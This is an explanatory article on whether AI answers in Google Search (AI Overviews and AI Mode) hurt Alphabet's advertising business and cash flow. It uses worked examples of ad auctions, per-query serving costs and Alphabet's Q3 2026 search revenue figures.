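# The cost of AI search to Alphabet

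## The October 2026 report and how Google Search earns money

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, takes about half of its revenue from advertising on Google Search. Since 2024, Google has been adding answers from a large language model (software that generates text in reply to a question) to search pages that used to consist mainly of links and ads. These answers take more computing than a list of links, and they change what people see and click on. A public argument began in late October 2026, when Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, over whether the answers also damage the advertising business that pays for them.

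Just after the results, the German computer-hardware site Hardwareluxx published Martin Gerke's *Alphabet verbrennt Milliarden*, whose full headline translates as "Alphabet is burning billions: Google's AI is becoming a problem for its own business". Gerke wrote that the growing use of AI in Google Search is creating more and more economic challenges for Alphabet.

That headline combines two claims. The first is that a query with an AI answer earns less from advertising than an ordinary query and costs more to answer. The main public support for this is a remark by Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, who told analysts about "lower monetization" in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) lists this among the reasons Google gave for slower growth in search revenue. The second claim is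 that Alphabet spends more cash on AI infrastructure than its business brings in. *谷歌的“大麻烦”* ("Google's 'big trouble'"), by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, compares $42.3 billion of cash from operations in the quarter with $51.4 billion of spending on long-lived assets, a shortfall of $9.1 billion.

News reports tend to combine two separate questions, whether AI answers make a profit and whether Alphabet is running short of cash. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which quotes the technology site The Register, presents the low earnings of AI Mode as "a worry given that Google is spending enormous sums on infrastructure". Much of that infrastructure has little to do with search. Google Cloud rents computing to other companies, and its revenue rose 103% in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net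 income* (2026). A company could profit from every AI answer and still run short of cash if it built data centers for cloud customers fast enough, or lose money on every answer and have cash to spare. The two questions need separate evidence, and judging either requires knowing how a search earns money.

### From a search to a payment

Suppose someone searches Google for "running shoes for flat feet". Shoe brands and shops have already told Google that they want to appear for searches like this one, and each has set a bid, the most it will pay for a click. Google's software holds an auction among them in the fraction of a second before the page loads.

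The highest bid does not automatically win. Google earns nothing from an ad that everybody ignores, so it also estimates how likely this user is to click on each ad. In a simplified auction, Google multiplies the bid by that chance, ranks the advertisers by the result, and charges each winner just enough per click to stay ahead of the next one down. With three invented advertisers and room for two ads, the auction comes out like this:

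| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance | Place on the page | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 6% | $0.30 | First | $4.00 |
| B | $6.00 | 4% | $0.24 | Second | $3.75 |
| C | $3.00 | 5% | $0.15 | None | – |

A ranks above B despite bidding less. To keep first place, A needs a score of at least $0.24, so with a 6% chance of a click it pays $4.00 per click. B has to match C's score of $0.15, so with a 4% chance of a click it pays $3.75. On average, the page earns Google 6% of $4.00 plus 4% of $3.75, or 39 cents. The real auction also considers the quality of the ad and the page it links to, and sets minimum prices, but the principle is the same.

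Those 39 cents are an average. About nine users in ten click on neither ad, and Google earns nothing from them. When the tenth clicks on one, Google charges the advertiser. If that user arrived through a browser or phone whose maker has a distribution deal with Google, Google pays the maker part of that money. Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary* lists such payments under traffic acquisition costs.

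Most searches never reach a contested ad auction, because no advertiser wants to pay to reach someone looking up the weather, the spelling of a word, or the address of a site they already know. Google has said that about 80% of searches carry no ads at the top of the page. Revenue from a small share of searches, the commercial ones, therefore pays for the rest. An AI answer to a question about the boiling point of water puts no advertising revenue at risk, but it adds to computing costs.

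Alphabet books the money from paid clicks in a line of its accounts called Search and other. The "other" covers ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, and clicks on those count as paid clicks too. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, quotes the company's definition of cost-per-click: "click-driven revenues divided by our total number of paid clicks". Alphabet publishes how fast paid clicks and cost-per-click grow from year to year. It does not publish the monetization rate, which is the advertising revenue earned per search query and the quantity that the first claim is really about. The three are related in a simple way:

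monetization rate = (paid clicks ÷ queries) × cost-per-click

Google said in March 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. "Search and other" brought in $198 billion in 2024, which gives a rough estimate of no more than about four cents of revenue per search. The figure for search alone is a little lower, because "Search and other" includes ads in Gmail, Maps and Play.

AI answers can affect every part of that formula. They may satisfy people who would otherwise have clicked on an ad, or help Google understand what a shopper wants, so that advertisers bid more for the click. They can also bring in more queries, which lowers the average revenue per query if the added queries earn little. It matters a great deal whether an AI query is an incremental query, which nobody would have made without the AI feature, or a displaced query, which would otherwise have been an ordinary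 search.

If 1,000 ordinary searches earn four cents each, Google makes $40. If people then make 100 incremental AI queries that earn one cent each, Google makes $41 from 1,100 queries. If instead 100 of the original searches move to the AI feature and earn one cent each, Google makes $37 from 1,000 queries. Google gains a dollar in the first case and loses three in the second, but the monetization rate falls to about 3.7 cents per query in both. Schindler's remark about lower monetization is therefore not enough to determine whether AI Mode has cost Google any revenue. He also told investors, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, that most AI Mode queries are incremental. If he is right, the first case is closer to the truth, and the remaining question is whether the extra dollar covers the cost of computing 100 extra answers.

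Google loses no revenue when a displaced query would have shown no ads, but it may lose several dollars when the query is about mortgages or car insurance. Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage at which a shopper has not yet decided what to buy. Clicks at that stage usually sell for less, although they may lead to a purchase later.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

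In May 2023 Google announced an experiment called "search generative experience", which placed a short written answer above the links and let users ask follow-up questions. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, observed that a summary or a dialogue seemed to leave far less room for ads than a page of results. Elizabeth Reid, then Google's vice president for Search, told him that her team was already trying ads in various positions around the answer, as well as "native" ads inside it. Google did not yet know whether it could earn as much from such pages as from ordinary ones.

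The experiment became AI Overviews, which Google released to users in the United States in May 2024 and then to most of the world. An AI Overview is a summary, usually a few sentences or a short list with links to sources, that Google places above or among the ordinary results. Google's systems decide which queries get one, without the user asking. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, describes the danger to Google: someone who already has the answer need not scroll down to the links and ads. This description is too simple, since Google also sells ad space above overviews and inside some of them. Measurements are needed to show how many clicks Google actually loses.

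Google introduced AI Mode later, opening it to volunteers as an experiment in March 2025 and to everyone in the United States that May. In August it expanded AI Mode, in English only, to about 180 more countries and territories, and in October 2025 it added about 35 languages and about 40 more countries and territories. AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation. The user gets a longer answer that includes links and can ask further questions, which the system answers using the earlier exchange as context. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. Longer queries give advertisers more information, but a conversation has no standard block of ads at the top, so Google has had to work out where to place advertising.

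Google has also been slow to sell ads in AI Mode. According to The Register's account on Slashdot, it turned on ads alongside AI Mode searches worldwide only at the end of October 2026, having first tested them in the United States alone. Because a query that cannot show an ad earns nothing, some of the low monetization in the third quarter must reflect Google's limits on ads there. It is too early to know how much of the gap will close now that Google has lifted them.

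Google has been more positive about AI Overviews. In July 2026, Schindler called monetization on queries with overviews encouraging, even as Google extended the feature to more commercial queries, according to the trade site PPC Land. He gave no figure. The contrast with his October remark matters because headlines about "AI search" often apply Google's concession about AI Mode to both products.

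Google put AI Overviews at more than 2 billion monthly users in July 2025. A year later, Sundar Pichai (2026), chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly active users. The AI Overviews figure includes anyone whose search triggers a summary, whereas AI Mode has mostly drawn people who chose to open it. A calculation of cost or revenue would need the number of queries each product handles. Neither figure shows this, because someone who tries AI Mode once in a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot, is a separate product with its own audience.

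In the same remarks, Pichai also said that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes them as merging with traditional Search into a single product. This will make arguments about monetization harder to settle. When a shopper reads an overview, asks a follow-up question, and then clicks on an ad, Google has to decide which product earned the money, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

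### What a server purchase does to the accounts

The second claim, about burning billions, depends on a few accounting terms that reports often use interchangeably. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centers. Depreciation spreads the price of such an asset over its useful life as a yearly charge against profit. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from operations minus capital expenditure.

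Imagine a small firm that takes in $50,000 a year more in cash than it pays out for wages, electricity and other running costs. On the first day of year 1 it buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years. Leaving out taxes, its accounts look like this:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $50,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Capital expenditure | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
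| Free cash flow | −$10,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 |
| Depreciation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit | $40,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |

In year 1 the firm both "burned" $10,000 and made a profit of $40,000. The figures differ because free cash flow counts the full cost at once, while profit spreads it over six years. Over the six years, the totals are the same.

If the firm buys another such server every January while its income stays flat, its free cash flow is minus $10,000 every year. Depreciation climbs from $10,000 in the first year to $60,000 in the sixth, turning the $40,000 profit into a $10,000 loss. A firm that is investing heavily can therefore report healthy profits for some years before they reflect the full cost. Whether that ends badly depends on how much extra income the new servers bring in, which this example assumes is zero.

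According to Alphabet, as of September 2025 it depreciated servers and network equipment in equal yearly amounts over about six years, and data center and office buildings over seven to forty years. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so Alphabet spends cash on building a data center long before the cost reduces its profit. The timing of supplier payments can also shift capital expenditure from one quarter to the next, so a single quarter's cash flow can be misleading.

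None of these figures covers search alone. Alphabet reports Google Search in a segment called Google Services, together with YouTube, Android, Maps and its phones, and it allocates the cost of shared computing among its segments. It reports much of the cost of developing its general AI models outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities". The accounts also don't separate servers that answer search queries from servers that run cloud customers' software.

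The first claim depends on a narrower figure, the serving cost, which is the cost of the computing for one query, excluding the cost of training the model. Alphabet does not publish this figure, but engineers estimate it from the hardware and the number of tokens processed. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. A model that reads several web pages before writing a paragraph processes thousands of tokens for a single question.

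## What an AI answer costs to produce

An ordinary search is cheap because Google does most of the work before anyone asks. Its software copies billions of web pages and builds an index that lists the pages on which each word appears. When a query arrives, Google's servers look up its words, rank the matching pages, run the ad auction and assemble the results page, usually in well under a second. Language models have helped with the ranking for years, but they are small and score pages instead of writing text. An AI answer needs much of the same work, plus a larger model that reads and writes text.

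### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks AI Mode which running shoes suit a heavy runner with flat feet who is training for a road marathon. A single web page is unlikely to cover all of that, so a language model splits the question into narrower searches, perhaps one about flat feet, one about cushioning for heavier runners and one about marathon shoes. Google calls this "query fan-out". Each search goes through the index and the ranking software as a typed query would, whereas an ordinary search needs this retrieval step only once. AI Overviews can save some of the work, because Google has to fetch ordinary results to show alongside them anyway.

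Next, the software joins the question, Google's standing instructions and passages from the retrieved pages into one long text. The model reads this text and then writes the answer, two steps that an ordinary search doesn't have. It can process all the tokens in the text at once, which makes good use of the chips. But it writes the answer one token at a time, calculating each from everything that came before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch from memory the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The chips spend much of their time waiting for that data, so a token the model writes costs several times as much as one it reads.

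A follow-up question repeats the process with the earlier exchange added as context, so the tenth question in a conversation can cost a good deal more to answer than the first. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up.

The greater length of AI Mode queries adds little to the cost by itself, since going from four words to twelve adds about eleven tokens to a text of several thousand. A detailed question raises the cost because it tends to need more searches, more pages and a longer answer. Pictures and documents raise it more directly, since a picture can take up several hundred tokens and a long document tens of thousands. In February 2026 Pichai said that nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. By the third quarter about one in five used voice, images or documents, according to *Alphabet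 shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Reasoning can raise the cost even more. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they have to generate that text token by token even if the user never sees it. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, generating both costs eleven times as much as generating the answer alone.

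### A worked example

These steps add up to a simple formula:

serving cost = tokens read × cost per token read + tokens written × cost per token written + retrieval

Google does not publish its cost per token, but the prices it charges outside developers to use its models give a rough upper limit on that cost, unless it sells at a loss. In December 2025, Google launched Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million tokens written, and made it the default model in AI Mode.

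The best-known outside estimate for retrieval dates from early 2023, when Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that an ordinary Google search cost about 0.2 cents. The example below assumes half that, 0.1 cents, for each search the AI feature adds, because such a search needs no ad auction or results page of its own. The token counts and the numbers of searches are also assumptions.

| | AI Overview | AI Mode, first answer | AI Mode, follow-up |
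|---|---|---|---|
| Added searches | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Tokens read | 8,000 | 20,000 | 28,600 |
| Tokens written | 300 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of reading | 0.40¢ | 1.00¢ | 1.43¢ |
| Cost of writing | 0.09¢ | 0.48¢ | 0.48¢ |
| Cost of retrieval | 0.10¢ | 0.50¢ | 0.20¢ |
| Serving cost | 0.59¢ | 1.98¢ | 2.11¢ |

Each AI Mode answer here consists of 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 600 tokens that the user sees. For the follow-up, the model rereads the first 20,000 tokens, then reads the 600-token answer and 8,000 tokens of new material. Reading costs more than writing in every column because the model reads so much more than it writes, even though the price per written token is six times as high. Google could save more by giving the model shorter passages than by asking it for shorter answers.

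In the earlier example, 100 incremental AI Mode queries brought in one dollar. Answering them would cost $1.98 at developer prices, so Google would lose 98 cents. It would break even if its own costs were about half of those in the table. An AI Overview looks much less likely to lose money, because its cost of 0.59 cents is about a seventh of the average revenue per search, which is at most about four cents.

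The ceiling depends on the choice of model. Google launched a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, at four times the price per token of Gemini 3 Flash, which would raise the ceiling for the first AI Mode answer to 6.42 cents. Google has also released newer small models since Gemini 3 Flash, and using their prices would change the ceiling in proportion. Google's own cost is probably lower, because developer prices presumably include a profit margin and Google can tune its own software for search in ways that an outside developer can't.

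### The estimates of 2023

The idea that AI answers would ruin the economics of search dates from the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. He expected the cost to fall as engineers improved the models. Morgan Stanley's analysts calculated that Google's expenses could rise by $6 billion in 2024 if Google used such a model to give 50-word answers to half of its queries.

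Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated the same month that ChatGPT cost 0.36 cents per query in computing hardware. That was less than twice Morgan Stanley's figure for an ordinary search, rather than ten times. But because of the number of Google searches, they calculated that adding ChatGPT to every one would cost about $36 billion a year.

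The similar claim that an AI prompt uses ten times as much electricity as a search is not independent evidence. The researcher Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a prompt uses about 3 watt-hours. One way de Vries reached this figure was to multiply Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by Hennessy's factor of ten. De Vries also noted that SemiAnalysis's hardware estimate gave a similar result.

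Tokens have become far cheaper since then. In February 2023 OpenAI charged developers $20 per million tokens for its most capable GPT-3.5 model, whether the model read or wrote them. At that price the tokens in the first AI Mode answer above would have cost 43 cents, compared with about 1.5 cents at the price of Gemini 3 Flash. The older model could not have produced that answer, because it could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

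The other change is that search answers now draw on many retrieved passages, which offsets part of the saving. Chatbots in early 2023 answered mostly from their training, so they had little text to process apart from the question. The ceiling for the first AI Mode answer, 1.98 cents, is still about ten times Morgan Stanley's figure of a fifth of a cent, and the ceiling for an AI Overview is about three times Morgan Stanley's figure. Hennessy's ratio could therefore still hold for a long answer if Google's costs were close to its prices. The best evidence that its costs are lower comes from Google's own measurements.

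### What Google measured

In August 2025, Google researchers reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May of that year (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). They compared this to watching less than nine seconds of television.

Earlier researchers mostly had to guess at the hardware or run a model on a few chips in a laboratory. Elsworth and colleagues had access to the machines that serve the public. They identified every model behind the Gemini app, including small supporting models that classify and route prompts. They then measured the power drawn by the computers that ran those models, added the energy for cooling and power conversion, and divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

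The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02, and data center overhead used another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centers, lowered the result to 0.10 watt-hours. Estimates of the energy per prompt can therefore differ by a factor of more than two even when they describe the same system.

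Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median from an average for each model, not from separate measurements of each prompt. They ranked the models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few prompts, such as those with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy.

The median describes a typical user's prompt, but estimating a bill requires the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 5 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 and the mean is about 0.72. The paper does not give the mean, the number of prompts or the number of tokens per prompt.

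The study of Gemini prompts also excluded training, data storage, the user's own device and the network outside Google's data centers. More importantly for search, it covered the Gemini app and not AI Overviews or AI Mode. A median Gemini prompt may be a request for a poem or a polite email that involves no web pages, and the study appears to exclude the servers that look up pages in the search index.

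At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million median prompts would cost about $19. The hardware costs far more. If an AI chip, along with its share of the surrounding equipment and cooling, draws one kilowatt and rents for $3 an hour, the median prompt's 0.24 watt-hours corresponds to a little under one second of its time, or about 0.07 cents. That is roughly an eighth of the ceiling for an AI Overview. The mean cost would be higher, as would the cost of a prompt that requires reading several web pages, but Google could probably produce a short answer for well below the developer price.

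### How fast the cost has fallen

Google's executives have told investors several times that costs are falling, usually giving the drop as a percentage. Search Engine Journal, covering the results for the third quarter of 2024, reported that Google had cut the cost of AI Overview queries by 90% over 18 months while doubling the size of the Gemini model. The feature was still an experiment at the start of that period, so the 90% cut is measured against a system that Google had hardly begun to optimize.

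In February 2026 Pichai said that "Gemini serving unit costs" had fallen 78% over the course of 2025. He did not define the unit. If the unit was a token, an answer that used four and a half times as many tokens at the end of the year as at the beginning would have cost about the same. The figure also covers Gemini in general, including the app and the models that Google sells to companies.

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that Google had reduced the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. AI Overviews got the upgrade only in late January, so their saving took about three months. However, the comparison starts after the upgrade, so if Gemini 3 cost more to run than the model it replaced, some of the reduction only offset that increase.

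In July 2026, Pichai said, without giving a figure, that the cost of AI Mode responses was at its lowest level since launch, even with more advanced capabilities. This is the most useful of the statements for judging AI Mode because it covers whole AI Mode responses and compares their cost with that in every earlier quarter.

The reported falls of 90%, 78% and 30% can't be reliably multiplied to conclude that costs are now about 1.5% of the original, because they describe different products and units, and nobody outside Google knows what happened in the periods between them. Energy use also fell. Elsworth and colleagues found that the electricity per median Gemini prompt dropped by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Executives have an interest in telling investors that costs are falling, but the prices developers pay for tokens have also dropped steeply, and in a competitive market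 those cuts would be hard to sustain for long if costs were not falling.

### How Google makes answers cheaper

Better models have reduced energy use the most. Elsworth and colleagues attributed a factor of 23 in the 33-fold fall to model improvements and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

One such improvement is distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability but needs far less computing, and Google makes its Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for any one token. According to Elsworth and colleagues, this can reduce computing and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. Google also stores the numbers inside its models with fewer digits, so chips have less data to fetch.

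A small model is good enough for many questions but not all of them, so a search engine can route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Google said in November 2025 that Search would send its most difficult questions to Gemini 3 and keep using faster models for simple ones. Suppose the large model costs 2 cents per answer and the small one 0.3 cents. If the small model can handle 80% of questions, the average cost falls from 2 cents to 0.64 cents. The risk is that the software misclassifies a hard question as easy and sends it to a model that answers it incorrectly.

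As a model reads a text, it produces intermediate results for each token. Google can cache these, meaning store them for reuse, for the rest of the conversation so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Google passes on some of this saving to developers, who pay a tenth of the normal reading price for stored tokens with Gemini 3 Flash. In the worked example, storing the first exchange would lower the cost of the follow-up from 2.11 cents to about 1.18.

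A search engine can also store a complete answer and show it to everyone who asks the same thing. This works for "how long to boil an egg", which many people ask in nearly the same words, but less well for the long questions typical of AI Mode. It also fails when the answer depends on the user. In 2026 Google added a feature to AI Mode called Personal Intelligence, which tailors responses to each person. Tailoring can make answers more useful but also more expensive for Google to produce.

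Batching reduces the time that chips spend waiting for memory. A chip fetches the model's weights once and writes the next token for dozens of users, which spreads the cost of the fetch across them, instead of fetching the weights separately for each user. Larger batches can make each user wait longer, so engineers balance cost against speed. Google's volume helps because a service with constant traffic can fill a batch almost immediately. Some laboratory tests run one prompt at a time, which is one reason they tend to produce higher energy figures than Google's.

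Another technique, speculative decoding, has a small model predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions at once. When they are correct, the answer needs fewer passes through the large model and is faster to produce.

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs. It still buys chips from Nvidia, but it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin for work that runs on its own chips. Pichai said in April 2026 that the TPU 8i, a chip for running models, offers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. If that holds for search, the same work would cost about 44% less on the new chips. But Google has to buy the chips first, and it gets the saving only as it installs them.

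### Why the total can still rise

The total cost of AI answers is the cost of one answer multiplied by the number of answers, and that number has been growing quickly. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, nearly seven times the 480 trillion Google reported in May 2025. If the cost per token fell by 78% over the same period, the total would still rise by almost half. This is only an illustration, since the figures for cost and volume cover slightly different periods and Google may not have meant the cost per token.

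Not all of that growth comes from search. In the first half of 2026, customers who connect directly to Google's models used 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute, or between a fifth and a third of the monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion. The rest includes tokens used by search, the Gemini app, Google's office software and its own programmers, but Google does not say how many each uses.

Lower costs also encourage more use. Google can afford to show overviews for more queries or to use a better model for them. In 2024 it doubled the size of the model behind AI Overviews while cutting the cost. Users also respond by searching more. Pichai reported in February 2026 that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. In October he told investors that total search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, although, as Abu-Fadel points out, he did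 not give the rate.

If all 5 trillion searches a year came with an AI Overview at the ceiling of 0.59 cents each, the cost would be about $30 billion, or 15% of "Search and other" revenue in 2024. That would reduce the business's profits but not eliminate them. The real cost of AI Overviews should be much lower, because many searches do not get one and Google's own cost per answer is probably below the ceiling. AI Mode would add to the total. It costs more than three times as much per answer, so the total could rise considerably if people moved most of their searches to it.

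Pichai said in July 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more computing than it could provide. During such a shortage, Google cannot rent a chip to a cloud customer if it is using that chip to answer free search queries. The cost to Alphabet is then the income it gives up, which may be closer to the developer price than to the cost of the hardware and electricity. This part of the cost would disappear if Google built enough data centers to meet demand, but building them has pushed its planned capital expenditure so high.

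Alphabet has not disclosed how many AI answers it serves or what they cost to serve. It also has not said how many tokens they use, how often Search uses a larger model, or how many answers are retrieved from storage. It is unclear whether the "cost" in its statements to investors includes chip depreciation or only the expense of running the chips.

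## What Alphabet's accounts show about search revenue

Google's search revenue is still growing, but more slowly than it was in the spring. In the third quarter of 2026, "Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion, 12% more than a year earlier but below the $64.85 billion or so that analysts had expected. The shortfall helped set off a fall in Alphabet's share price. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) puts the loss in market value at nearly $500 billion.

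The summary on Slashdot puts the revenue at $63.25 billion, while Xinhua, citing the company's earnings report, puts it at $63.35 billion. Growth rounds to 12% with either figure.

| Quarter | Search and other | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $56.57 billion | 15% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $63 billion | 17% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $60.40 billion | 19% |
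| Second quarter of 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US financial regulator. Pichai gave the figure of 17% growth for the end of 2025 in the *Q4 earnings call*.

Revenue rose by only about $80 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion between the same quarters of 2025. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually good. Analysts had expected $54.99 billion for that quarter, according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025), and Google exceeded their forecast by almost $1.6 billion.

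A strong quarter lowers the growth rate for the same quarter a year later. Search revenue grew 10%, 12% and 15% in the first three quarters of 2025, so each quarter of 2026 had a harder comparison than the one before. Measuring growth over two years removes most of this effect. On that measure, revenue was up 31% in the first quarter of 2026, 30% in the second and 28% in the third. If two-year growth had stayed at 30%, annual growth in the third quarter would have been 13% or 14%. The harder comparison therefore accounts for perhaps three of the five points by which growth fell, leaving two or three for Google to explain. Analysts seem to have allowed for the harder comparison, since their forecast implied growth of just under 15%.

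### Clicks and prices

Alphabet left paid clicks and cost-per-click out of its earnings release and put them in the longer quarterly filing. Paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and cost-per-click rose 4%, as Rijo found there. Multiplying the two gives the growth in revenue from clicks:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or about 12%

The same sum works for earlier periods, apart from small differences due to rounding.

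| Period | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | Clicks × price | Reported revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% | +14% | +15% |
| First half of 2026 | +13% | +4% | +18% | +18% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +13% | +3% | +16% | +17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% | +12% |

The slowdown came entirely from clicks, whose growth fell by five percentage points between the second and third quarters, while the price per click rose at least as fast as before. The accounts therefore don't support the idea that AI search is bringing Google many cheap clicks from people who are only browsing. They don't rule it out for AI Mode, where Google showed so few ads that even very cheap clicks would barely have changed the average price.

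The 8% growth in paid clicks is also not low by recent standards. Paid clicks had grown 7% a year earlier, and the 13% growth in the first half of 2026 was unusual.

One possible reason for that burst is AI Max, a tool that uses AI to match ads to a wider range of searches than an advertiser has chosen. Google made it available worldwide in September 2025. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Schindler said that it had "unlocked billions of net new queries" in that quarter. He meant searches that were new to the advertisers using the tool, so it could have raised paid clicks even if users searched no more than before. Such a gain would lift the annual growth rate for only about a year, after which the comparison quarter would include it too. The timing fits this explanation, but Alphabet has not published anything that would confirm it.

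Paid clicks include those on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so clicks on search ads may have grown more slowly than the total. Alphabet does not publish the split. If these other products supply a tenth of all paid clicks and their clicks grew 20% in the quarter, clicks on search ads grew only 6.7%, while the total grew 8%. Paid clicks also exclude clicks on ordinary links, so a publisher could lose half its visitors from Google without changing this figure.

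Splitting revenue into clicks and prices also helps to judge the reasons Google gave for the slowdown. According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), Schindler named currency movements, changes in advertiser spending and the lower monetization of AI Mode.

Exchange rates change the dollar value of a click paid for in euros or yen but not the number of clicks, so they can't explain why click growth fell from 13% to 8%. Alphabet lists them among the influences on cost-per-click but not on paid clicks. If currency held revenue back more in the third quarter than in the second, it should have slowed the growth in cost-per-click. That growth didn't slow, so something else, perhaps higher bids, must have offset the effect. Currency can still explain why revenue growth wasn't even higher.

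Tight advertising budgets could explain a fall in clicks alongside a rise in the price per click. Many advertisers set a daily budget, and their ads disappear for the rest of the day once they have spent it. A shop with $1,000 to spend can buy 250 clicks at $4.00 each. At $4.16 it can buy only 240, and if it also cuts its budget to $950, it gets 228.

AI Mode could have the same effect if people ask it questions they would once have typed into ordinary search, where they would have seen more ads. Both explanations predict fewer paid clicks without requiring lower prices, and readers can't distinguish between them using the accounts.

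### The missing count of searches

Pichai called query growth the fastest in five years but gave no number. Without one, nobody outside Google can work out whether the average search became more or less valuable. Dividing 1.08 (for the 8% growth in paid clicks) by the growth factor for queries would give the change in paid clicks per query. Dividing 1.12 (for the 12% growth in revenue) by the same factor would give the change in the monetization rate, which is revenue per query.

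| If queries grew by | Paid clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | +4% | +8% |
| 8% | no change | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | no change |
| 16% | −7% | −3% |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |

Revenue per query fell only if queries grew faster than search revenue, which rose 12%. The phrase "fastest in five years" isn't enough to tell whether they did, because Google hasn't published the growth rate for queries or the earlier rates it was compared with. If the previous high was 5%, query growth of 6% would have been the fastest and revenue per query would have risen, but if the previous high was 15%, queries grew by more than 15% and revenue per query fell.

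*Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) concludes that AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue. Schindler's remarks make that likely. The same claim about search as a whole would be much stronger, and it depends on the missing number.

Even a published number would need careful interpretation, because one conversation can produce many queries. Search Console, the tool that shows website owners how people find them on Google, counts every follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, according to GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*. If Pichai's figure follows the same rule, part of the record growth comes from people asking follow-up questions.

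Someone who used to make three searches before buying a tent, clicking on one ad along the way, might now ask AI Mode one question and four follow-ups and still click on one ad. Paid clicks per query would fall by 40%, from one in three to one in five, but Google would earn the same revenue. The extra queries would still reduce its profit in this case, because it would have to pay for five AI answers.

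Fast growth in app-store ads could also make search look stronger per query than it is, because those ads add paid clicks but presumably not search queries.

### What an average search earns

The estimate of at most about four cents per search uses 2024 revenue of $198 billion. "Search and other" revenue rose to about $225 billion in 2025 and about $250 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Dividing the newest figure by Google's March 2025 count of 5 trillion searches a year gives five cents, but this mixes new revenue with an old count. If people now make 6 trillion searches a year, the average is about 4.2 cents.

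Search revenue in the latest twelve months was about 26% higher than in 2024. Revenue per search would have fallen over that time only if the number of searches grew by more than 26%, or about 14% a year. That is possible, since AI Overviews and AI Mode both spread widely in this period, but it would be a lot of growth for a service that nearly everybody online was already using. A long decline in revenue per search therefore seems unlikely to have begun before 2026.

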